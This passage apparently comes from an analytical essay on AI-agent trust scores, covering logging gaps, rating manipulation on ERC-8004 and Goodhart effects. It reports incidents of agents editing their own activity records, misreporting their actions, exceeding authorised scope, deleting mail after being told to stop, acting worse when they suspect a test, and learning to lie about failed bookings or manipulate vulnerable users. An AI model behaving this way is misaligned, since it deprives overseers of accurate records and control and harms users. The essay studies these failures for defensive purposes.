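Some conduct never reaches the log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped a safety filter from blocking traffic from about 50,000 contractors. The setting also turned off the filter's logging, so nobody could find the dangerous exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. These were people's chats rather than agents' actions, but an agent platform could easily have a similar setting, and its logs would then show the fewest violations for the periods when the agent was least supervised.

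An agent can also tamper with the evidence. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Banks now treat this as a risk. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that US banks were tightening controls on their own agents. According to The News' *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, which retells the Reuters report, they are separating activity records from the agents so that the agents can't alter them.

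Even an accurate log may contain too little detail to interpret. Renee Davis's guest column in SiliconANGLE, *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), points out that ordinary logs can show that a transaction took place without showing the instructions and inputs that led to it. If Ruth's log contains only "payment, $104.10", an investigator can't tell whether the agent paid because the bill was due or because it followed instructions in an email.

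### Blocked attempts

Suppose none of the 10,000 actions was a violation, but the software blocked ten further attempts at one. An issuer could ignore the attempts because nothing happened, or count them as ten violations. Either choice is defensible, depending on whether the score is meant to measure only completed violations or attempted ones as well.

The rate of violations that get past the operator's software is at most about 0.03%, as before. The agent attempts violations at a rate of about 0.1%, with a range of roughly 0.05% to 0.18% due to chance. A bank that relies on the operator's software can use the 0.03% figure, but one that would run the agent under its own rules needs the rate of attempts, because the operator's software won't be there to block them.

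Both AISI and Anthropic ran their tests without the filters used on public models, and Anthropic says those filters would have blocked what its models did. A record from public use might therefore contain no completed violations of this kind, even if the model was just as inclined to attempt them. The issuer should at least report which safeguards were active while the record was compiled.

Similarly, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that an agent can go well beyond its authorised scope without causing harm, and that a test which looks only at consequences would score this as safe. If Ruth's agent reads her colleague's private attachments and does nothing with them, this will appear in a record of permission violations but not in a record of harms, so the record of violations gives an earlier warning.

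### A new model, prompt or tool

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In some tests, it also misreported what it had done, so any log that relied on its own account of those tests would have been wrong.

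The new version did handle complex tasks better and was less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. Persistence may well have caused some of the overstepping, although OpenAI was still investigating. Because many trust score formulas reward completed tasks, the upgrade could have raised the score of an agent that had become less trustworthy.

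If OpenAI had released the model and the operator had switched Ruth's agent to it, *n* would, strictly speaking, have gone back to zero, and with no actions there is no useful bound.

Starting from zero after every small update seems excessive, since new versions usually share much of their design and training with old ones. An issuer could count each old action as a fraction of a new one. At one tenth, Ruth's agent would keep the equivalent of 1,000 clean actions, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. But the issuer has to choose the fraction by judgement, because data from old versions can't show that it is right. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at what a compliance history is supposed to measure, and OpenAI learned this by testing the new version.

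Changes to prompts and tools also matter. The 10.5% to 26.6% range in *DelegationBench* covers three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two reasoning settings as well as four models. If Ruth connects her savings account, the old log contains no actions with that tool, so it can't include a misuse of it. An issuer should record every change of model, prompt and tools in the log, and show how many of the logged actions the current combination took.

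### Safe tasks and dangerous ones

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her real email account. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, SmarterArticles recounts, it began deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop, until she ran to her computer. The real inbox was much larger, and the software seems to have dropped the rule about waiting when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory.

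Yue's record was unusually relevant because it showed weeks of good behaviour by the same agent on the same task. Only the size of the inbox had changed, and few people would have thought to check that. Ruth's bank would have much weaker evidence if it used a record of booking appointments to judge how an agent would handle payments.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest judging the size of the leap by whether someone can undo the action. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it isn't. If Ruth's agent wrote 5,000 drafts that she checked and sent herself, the record shows that it writes acceptable drafts. It shows little about what the agent would send if nobody checked, because Ruth corrected its mistakes before sending the emails.

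An agent may also have a clean record because it wasn't capable of doing much harm. AISI had allowed internet access during its tests because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed, so the earlier record may be less clean than it seemed.

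Failures also tend to do more harm when the agent is more capable. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because it could do more damage when it failed and people would give it more autonomy. If an upgrade halves the violation rate but makes each violation ten times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as high, even though a score based on the violation rate would go up.

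### Copies of one model

The operator could pool the records of every copy of Ruth's agent. If 1,000 customers have the same agent and each copy has 10,000 clean actions, the total is ten million, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.00003% on the failure rate. Pooling is a good way to measure ordinary mistakes, because different customers present the agent with different situations. But copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so the right trigger could make them all fail together.

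Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of a serious violation in any month. If the copies fail independently, the operator should expect about one violation a month, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 160,000. If they fail only together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail at once, and the chance of a clean year is 98.8%. A clean year is therefore strong evidence against independent failures at this rate, but it barely reduces the probability of a shared failure.

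Some of the failures in the 2026 incidents appear to be related. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found involved the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacking the same company. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. As evidence of how Opus 4.7 behaves in general, these runs are closer to one observation than four.

Some reputation systems account for agents that share a model. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents debate a question and software combines their answers. The system groups agents that run on the same model and caps each group's influence, so five copies that agree don't count as five independent sources. It also judges each agent's current answer instead of relying only on its past. On a set of maths problems without attackers, it answered 66.75% correctly, 7.5 percentage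 points more than the best alternative. Its results on other tasks without attackers were mixed. Because the design combines several ideas, the maths result doesn't show how much the cap contributed. The principle is still sensible for trust scores, and an issuer that pools records should state how many different models produced them.

### Agents that recognise a test

Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced models, in controlled settings, detected evaluations or deliberately changed their behaviour during them. Good test results may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

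If an agent behaves differently when observed, clean tests lower the upper bound only on its violation rate under observation, however many are run. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses models' awareness of evaluations as part of its argument that the model couldn't have undermined the company's assessment of it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how reliably that assessment would have detected a problem.

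Some of the incidents at Anthropic suggest that agents can behave worse when they suspect a test. Early in one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. AISI's evidence about what its agents believed is also mixed. A test can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, and an issuer can't correct the score without knowing which.

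A history of everyday work has an advantage here because most of it comes from real tasks. Ruth's agent has little reason to think that her electricity bill is a test. The advantage shrinks if the agent can tell which actions someone will review, so an auditor should choose actions at random, after the agent has taken them.

### The case for using a record anyway

A record is often the best evidence a relying party has. Suppose a bank knows that half of the agents it deals with commit a violation once in 1,000 actions and the other half once in 100,000. Before the bank sees any record, the odds that Ruth's agent belongs to the better half are even. After 10,000 clean actions, they are about 20,000 to 1. If the worse half committed a violation once in 20,000 actions instead, the same record would raise the odds to only 1.5 to 1. A clean record therefore helps the bank rule out careless agents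 much more than it helps distinguish good agents from excellent ones. For small payments, the bank may only need to rule out the careless ones.

Refusing to use records also has drawbacks, because a bank that ignored them would have to treat every properly identified agent alike. It could block them all, in which case Ruth loses a service that has worked well for her, or it could ask her to approve every action, which people aren't good at. Laboratory tests can provide some of the missing evidence, but they cover only situations that someone thought to include. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former official at a US bank regulator, says in The News that agents can show behaviour after deployment that testing didn't find, and that banks are putting more emphasis on monitoring them in use.

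Records from before the 2026 incidents also contained warning signs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes its incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. An outsider who read these documents couldn't have predicted the break-ins, but would have had good reason not to leave the models unsupervised with an open internet connection.

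When an operator changes an agent's model, past violations remain more informative than past good behaviour. One violation proves that the agent can break a rule, and a clean record of any length can't rule that out. It therefore seems reasonable for the issuer to discount the clean history heavily after a model change, and to keep the violations on record until the new version has handled similar situations without repeating them.

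## How outsiders and operators manipulate scores

An operator has a reason to remove violations from its agent's record, and a competitor has a reason to add false ones. Both can do this easily when a score depends on reports from strangers. The basic technique is the Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities and presents them as independent reviewers or agents.

The best evidence comes from ERC-8004, the open standard for recording agents and feedback on a blockchain. Its contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026, and blockchain markets held more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xihan Xiong and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) is the first large study of the standard. It covers registrations and ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch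 until 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

### How ERC-8004 records feedback

Anyone can open a blockchain account, called a wallet, without giving a name. The wallet's owner can then rate an agent by sending the registry a number, up to two free-form labels called tags, and optionally a link to a file with more detail. The only cost is the network's transaction fee. The registry stores the rating publicly but computes no official score. A relying party requests an average from the registry and chooses which reviewers and tags to include.

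The contract's only rule against cheating is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. Because the rule compares wallet addresses, the company behind Ruth's agent could praise its own product just by opening a second wallet and sending it enough money for the fee.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let only clients whom the agent had authorised leave feedback. This would have hindered a hostile competitor, who would first have had to get the agent to accept a task, but it would have done little against an operator that authorised its own wallets. A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* kept the requirement but acknowledged that it only partly reduced spam. The contracts now in use don't require authorisation.

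### What the measurement found

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it, and ERC-8004's ratings failed all four. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

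Reviewers' scores aren't comparable because the number can be a star rating, a percentage, a yes-or-no answer or even revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the tag "review" rated out of 5 and others out of 100. If one client gives Ruth's agent 90 out of 100 for quality and another enters 1 to confirm that the agent is online, the plain average is 45.5.

The study's main figures for the other conditions are:

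| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
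| Rated agents with no feedback after removal of those ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

"Evidence" here means that the reviewer mentioned a payment or a task in their file. A reviewer could have dealt with the agent without mentioning it, so the researchers also searched the payment history of every reviewer on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for small payments between programs. This doesn't prove that the others invented their ratings, because they could have used a free service or paid some other way.

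Ratings that cite a payment are no more credible than those that don't, because the registry doesn't check the claim. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the cost of an attack with the money at stake. The median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. Raising an agent's score doesn't automatically earn an attacker that amount, however, and few people would attack for so little. The comparison shows that the fee is too low to deter attackers, but the study doesn't establish whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money.

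### How many ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and someone wants to raise the mean to a target *t* by adding *k* ratings at the maximum *M*. The new mean is (nm + kM) / (n + k). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *k* gives:

k = n(t − m) / (M − t), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 out of 100 needs 20 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs only one. At the median fees in the study, 20 ratings would cost about five cents on Base or $1.10 on Ethereum.

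Most agents are close to the second case. In a separate count on Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found 1,473 agents with feedback from exactly one client and only 179 with feedback from more. This helps explain why, on all three blockchains, Xiong and colleagues could move the median agent's score past 90 with one top rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer top ratings to pass 90.

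A score close to the maximum is harder to reach. Raising the agent with 20 ratings from 80 to 99 would take 380 top ratings, though they would still cost only about a dollar on Base.

Lowering a competitor's score is easier than raising one's own. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker can lower the mean to *t* by adding *n*(*m* − *t*) / *t* ratings of zero. Two zeros lower an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 95 to 86.4, while raising an agent with 20 ratings from 85 to 90 takes ten top ratings. The higher a relying party sets its threshold, the fewer zeros an attacker needs to push a good agent below it.

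These formulas assume that ratings stay between 0 and 100, but the deployed contract accepts almost any number, including negative ones, so one rating can move any agent to any score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

### How the study identified coordinated reviewers

A new wallet can't send a transaction until someone gives it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet and traced the money back to its source. If A funded B and B funded C, B and C belong to the same group. The researchers flagged reviewers who shared a source as possible participants in a coordinated campaign.

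This method could flag innocent people. The researchers ignored smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as sources of funds, but cryptocurrency exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets. If Ruth and the plumber both withdrew money from the same exchange, they could look like one person. A company that gives its staff or customers money for fees would create the same pattern. The researchers report no test of how often the method flags independent reviewers. The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source.

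Some groups of wallets behave in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The shared-funder test excludes wallets funded through a contract, so the researchers had to trace this operator separately.

Coordinated ratings aren't always meant to promote an agent, though. On BNB, 20 wallets with one funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day. A program clearly wrote them, but 73% of the scores were 70, an odd choice for promotion. When the researchers removed all flagged ratings on BNB, the scores they could still compute rose by a median of 9.1 points. An automated testing service might produce this pattern.

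Ethereum looks more like deliberate inflation. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents there that had a valid file, a listed service and at least one rating. Removing the flagged ratings lowered these agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points where other ratings remained. The true share of dishonest reviewers could still be well below the flagged share on all three blockchains. But an attack costs little regardless of how reviewers are flagged, and that is reason enough not to rely on a plain average.

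### The designers' answer

ERC-8004's designers never intended the raw average as a trust signal. During drafting, a post in the *ERC-8004* forum thread explained that people would combine ratings and filter or weight them by each reviewer's reputation, rather than decide trust on single ratings. Ethereum's later draft warns that averages without a filter on reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and says that others are expected to build reputation systems on the public data. The deployed contract requires anyone relying on the ratings to list the reviewers they want to include.

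These statements predate the study, and I know of no direct public reply to it. Xiong and colleagues did disclose their findings to the Ethereum team, and they revised the paper after receiving comments.

The designers' answer is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a buyer much. Ruth's bank would already have to know which reviewers are honest in order to list the ones worth including. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for tracking reviewers' reputations doesn't exist yet.

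Quicknode's explorer for the registry counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags. This excludes the rating of −155,000 but not 20 ratings of 100. Another participant in the forum thread on *ERC-8004* suggested treating a score as meaningful only if it has more than ten distinct sources and the number of sources is more than 30% of the number of ratings. But a source is a wallet, and ratings from 11 wallets would cost about three cents on Base, plus a small amount to fund the wallets.

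### Medians, proof of payment and deposits

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. A median works well against suppression. If an agent has 20 ratings of 95, two zeros pull the mean below 90, but the median stays at 95 until the attacker has added 20 zeros. A median is less useful against inflation. An agent with 20 ratings of 80 needs 20 top ratings to reach a median of 90, the same number it needs to reach a mean of 90. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs only one.

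The median also hides serious complaints from a minority. If an agent serves 15 clients well and robs the other five, its median rating can still be 100. A relying party that uses medians should therefore look at the worst ratings separately, although this makes false complaints somewhat more effective again.

To screen out reviewers who never dealt with the agent, the registry could require proof that a reviewer paid the agent's registered wallet before rating it. This would exclude most of the ratings in the study, but it would also exclude everyone who deals with an agent without paying it, such as the receptionist who moved a patient because of a false claim about Ruth's pain. The check also wouldn't stop an operator from paying its own agent, because the operator keeps the money.

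A deposit makes false ratings expensive because the reviewer loses the money if someone successfully disputes the rating. If a false rating is worth $0.70 to an attacker and disputes catch one in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $7 for the attack to lose money on average. A plumber with an honest complaint would have to put up the same $7 and trust whoever settles the dispute, so he might well decide not to complain.

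Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the influence of each person or company, however many wallets they control. They would group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, cap each group's contribution, and extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet in the owner's group. This addresses the Sybil problem more directly, but it relies on either the funding test, which may harm innocent people, or identity checks, which an open registry was meant to avoid.

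### Borrowed reputation

An operator can also create fake agents to endorse its real one. In the earlier PageRank example, Ruth's agent and the bank's each had a score of 0.4 and the dentist's had 0.2. Suppose the dentist's operator creates three fake agents that endorse only the dentist's agent. The dentist's agent endorses them in return and still endorses Ruth's. Its score rises to 0.36, and the scores of Ruth's agent and the bank's fall to 0.18 each, even though neither of those two has changed its endorsements.

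Cheng and Friedman showed in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no useful formula can be Sybil-proof if it is symmetric, meaning that it uses only the pattern of endorsements and gives no agent a special role. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake agents, one of which will occupy the same position as the best-rated agent in the original. A symmetric formula must give those two agents the same score.

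The solution is to compute trust from a particular starting point, such as Ruth's bank. Cheng and Friedman proved that some formulas of this kind are Sybil-proof, including one based on maximum flow. This formula limits how much trust each endorsement can carry and calculates the most that can flow from the bank to the agent. Fake agents can endorse one another as strongly as they like, but any trust that reaches them from the bank must still pass through the few endorsements that honest agents have given them.

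AgentValve applies this idea to payments. Each link has a monetary limit, and a payment goes through only if the links from payer to recipient have enough unused capacity. The software reserves that capacity until the payer gives feedback. If honest agents have extended two $10 links to an attacker's group, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any time, however many fakes it contains.

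Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler policies, which based payment limits on the total number or value of positive ratings, an attacker with 10,000 identities could receive 10,000 times as much money as an attacker with one. Under AgentValve, the amount stayed the same regardless of the number of identities. This limit follows mathematically from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended.

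The drawback is that many legitimate payments fail. The researchers built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them, whatever route the software chose. Even with the most generous route limits in the test, only 50 payments went through. Denser simulated networks carried nearly all payments, so the problem may shrink if such markets grow. Approving a direct payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer.

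AgentValve also gives malicious buyers a new way to harm others, because a buyer's negative feedback permanently uses up the capacity along the payment's route. If routes can have ten links, each dollar a malicious buyer pays to honest agents can destroy up to nine dollars of capacity between them. The system also depends on a set of starting agents that everyone assumes to be honest.

Endorsements can be useful even without such a network if the party relying on them makes the final decision. A draft Ethereum standard for endorsements lets an agent refuse to rely on another agent, and that refusal overrides any third-party endorsements when the first agent makes its own decisions. Ruth's bank could then reject an agent even if the dentist's agent recommends it.

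### Starting again under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. It helps whenever a system treats new agents better than agents with bad records, as KavachOS does.

Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models strangers who meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Some players leave and others arrive, and anyone can return under a new name for free. Everyone would be better off if newcomers were trusted from the start, but then a cheat could change names after every fraud. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement can do substantially better than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built up a record.

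Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating a client, and a new identity costs ten cents. If clients fully trust newcomers, the agent can cheat and restart indefinitely. Clients can make this unprofitable by giving newcomers only small jobs, so that an agent loses $60 in earnings with each new identity before it catches up, but every honest newcomer loses $60 too.

An entry fee can replace some of this lost business. In AgentValve, a new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives payment capacity of the same amount. A provider that pays $20 and then steals $20 gains nothing. However, if the victim doesn't report the theft before the deadline, the software treats the silence as neutral feedback and restores the capacity, so the provider can steal another $20. A fee also keeps out honest newcomers who can't afford it or aren't sure the market will be worth the fee.

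Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a free, irreplaceable identifier that a trusted body issues once to each participant in a market. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator or the principal, because one company can legitimately run thousands of agents. This would counter whitewashing, but one serious mistake would stay on a participant's record permanently unless the issuer let old violations expire.

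On ERC-8004, an operator may not even need to abandon the old identity, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. The operator could register the same agent on several blockchains and show customers the best score. Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the BNB and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both.

### Buying a good reputation

A fraudster can buy a reputation instead of building one. In ERC-8004, each agent's identity is a token that the owner can transfer, and the feedback stays attached to the token. The new owner can connect different software and keep the ratings.

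Transfers also have ordinary uses. One platform's account in the study registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different wallets, apparently to distribute identities to users. An issuer that treated every transfer as suspicious would penalise those users.

A registry could prevent open sales by making identities non-transferable, but an owner could still hand over the private key in secret or sell the company that holds it. The rule would also stop a legitimate buyer of Ruth's operator from keeping the agents' records. A less restrictive option is for the issuer to show the date of the last transfer and separate the ratings from before and after it. This wouldn't catch a secret sale either, but it would allow honest ones.

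### Padding the record

An operator can raise an agent's success rate by adding actions that rarely fail. If an agent committed 20 violations in 1,000 payments, its success rate is 98%. If the operator then has it open 9,000 emails without a violation, the rate rises to 99.8%, although the agent handles money no better than before. Splitting one task into ten logged steps has a similar effect.

Two agents with the same owner can also hire each other for trivial jobs and report success each time. *ERC-8259*, another draft for an agent registry, lists such "reputation farming loops" among its main risks. Requiring payments makes this only slightly more expensive. Stone's SwarmScore gives full credit for payment volume after 50 transactions. Sending the same dollar back and forth 50 times on Ethereum would cost about $0.70 to $3.40 at the fees Zhang and colleagues assume.

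An issuer can limit manipulation by scoring each kind of action separately, so that opened emails don't raise an agent's score for payments. It can also cap how much any one counterparty contributes to a score. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap would remove nearly all of that reviewer's influence.

Much honest business is repetitive, however. In the Ethereum data that Zhang and colleagues used, 87% of the transfers they kept were repeat payments from one owner to another. Ruth's agent pays the same power company every month, and a strict cap would discard most of those payments. The issuer could instead keep them as evidence that the agent pays this company reliably, without treating them as proof that it deals well with strangers.

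### Small tasks, then a large theft

A patient attacker can build a real reputation and then use it to commit one large fraud. Suppose an agent sells data reports for $5 and delivers 200 of them honestly. It then takes $3,000 for an order and delivers nothing. Its success rate is still 99.5%, and all 200 good ratings are authentic, so requiring proof of payment or testing for fake reviewers would not have helped.

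The obvious defence is to limit each order according to the value the agent has already delivered. AgentValve uses a similar rule. Each time a client gives positive feedback, the direct limit from that client to the provider rises by the amount of the payment. After 200 good orders of $5 from one client, the limit has risen by $1,000. The agent couldn't take $3,000 from that client through the direct link alone, but it could take $1,000 and still profit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits the money at risk at one moment but not losses over time.

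They also point out that a refund returns the client's money without removing the capacity the payment created. A provider could therefore offer generous refunds to satisfied clients and build up a high limit while earning little, and this preparation would look like good customer service.

Slower growth would reduce the possible theft, but an honest new provider would have to turn down large orders for longer. For the $3,000 order, it may be better to hold the payment until the client has checked the reports. The provider then waits for its money, and someone has to settle disputes, but the client's protection no longer depends on the provider's reputation.

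### A compromised or paid issuer

All these defences depend on the issuer being honest. ERC-8004 also specifies a registry for validators, who are meant to check an agent's work independently and post a verdict from 0 to 100. But the agent's owner requests the check and chooses the validator. CryptoSlate notes that the standard records validators' verdicts but doesn't ensure that the validators are honest. Xiong and colleagues found no such registry operating on the main networks during their study, so there is no evidence yet of how often owners would choose lenient validators.

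An issuer of trust scores that depends on fees from operators has a conflict of interest, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage bonds paid the agencies to rate the bonds and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. If relying parties paid the issuer instead, it would have more reason to catch bad agents, but it might be too strict because it would lose little by rejecting good ones.

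An attacker could also steal the issuer's signing key or feed the issuer false data. A strict limit on the age of a score doesn't help against a stolen key, because the attacker can sign a new score at any time. *ERC-8259* suggests requiring several signers for critical updates and limiting how much a score can change in a given period. The limit on changes slows down forgers, but it also delays honest corrections. If a score could fall by at most 50 points a day, an agent that started stealing with a score of 900 would take five days to fall below 700.

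A relying party can protect itself by recomputing the score from the underlying records, or by comparing scores from issuers that use different evidence. Recomputing requires the issuer to disclose records that may include Ruth's bills and the plumber's messages. The issuer could give them to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality instead of publishing them, but the relying party would then have to trust the auditor. Comparing issuers avoids this disclosure but costs more, and it doesn't help if the issuers rely on the same operator log.

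## How scores drift from the interests they should protect

A trust score can become misleading even if nobody forges a rating or steals a signing key. When a high score brings an agent more work and fewer checks, operators start building and choosing agents that score well. Some changes that raise a score also make an agent treat people better, but others don't. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people or systems are rewarded for scoring well on it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

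### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, so it accepts every case where *M* is high enough. In agent scoring, *G* is the agent's trustworthiness, *M* is its score, and the regulator is whoever sets the rules or the threshold, such as the issuer or Ruth's bank.

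In the regressional form, the score is trustworthiness plus random error:

M = G + error

An agent with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too. If agents' true trustworthiness averages 700 on a scale of 1,000, and both true trustworthiness and the errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 50, then on average half of a high scorer's lead over 700 is error. The bank should therefore expect an agent that scores 850 to have a true value of about 775. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of drift as apparently the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. But the bank would have to know how large the errors are, and it still couldn't tell which of the agents at 850 had been lucky.

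The effect of errors in a score also depends on the kind of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough, the agents with the highest scores can be worse than those just below them. For example, a logging fault that deleted every violation from a few operators' records could put their agents at the top of the ranking.

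In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary agents fails for unusual ones. For example, AGTP-TRUST counts rejected confirmations. An agent with 3% of its requests rejected probably makes better proposals than one with 10% rejected, but an agent with no rejections may have stopped asking for confirmation.

In the causal form, the regulator acts on something that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't cause it. An issuer might notice that agents which send a summary after each task get fewer complaints, because careful operators tend to add summaries. If it required every agent to send one, careless operators would comply, but their agents would otherwise behave as before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training, in which good answers tend to be longer, so training produces longer answers that are no better.

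In the adversarial form, someone with different goals responds to the measure. One variety is the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An operator could earn AGTP-TRUST's credit for escalating decisions by having its agent refer trivial doubts to a human. This could happen without any intent to defraud, if the operator simply tunes the agent to the issuer's published criteria.

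### What agents learn from approval and ratings

An operator can produce a misleading agent without training it to mislead. Suppose two versions of Ruth's agent each fail to make 5% of the bookings they attempt. One reports the failures and gets a bad rating for each. The other confirms every booking, including those that failed. If users rate the agent as soon as the conversation ends, the honest version has 95% approval and the other has 100%. An operator that keeps the better-rated version will keep the one that lies, and may not know why its ratings were higher.

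In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training can have the same effect. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, or ignored the failure and asked for more details.

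In simulated therapy conversations, the model also learned to encourage harmful wishes in users whose background suggested that they were gullible or dependent, while giving other users proper advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An auditor who interviewed 50 randomly chosen users of such an agent would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable ones. The vulnerable users' ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model had learned to give them answers they rated highly.

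Standard safety tests often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved safety test results. An issuer that relied on those tests could therefore have raised the score of a manipulative agent. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

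These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often commercial agents behave this way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers were correct. Training on correctness made the models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On factual questions, this was partly because the models hadn't learned to explain their answers convincingly. Training on the imperfect reward raised approval much more, but evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. A score based on approval could therefore barely change or fall when a model becomes more accurate, and rise when people accept more of its wrong answers.

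The evidence is stronger for some kinds of approval-seeking than for others:

- **Flattery.** Williams and colleagues' trained model agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. It is reasonable to expect milder versions in everyday agents, such as praise for Ruth's decisions just before a request for a rating.
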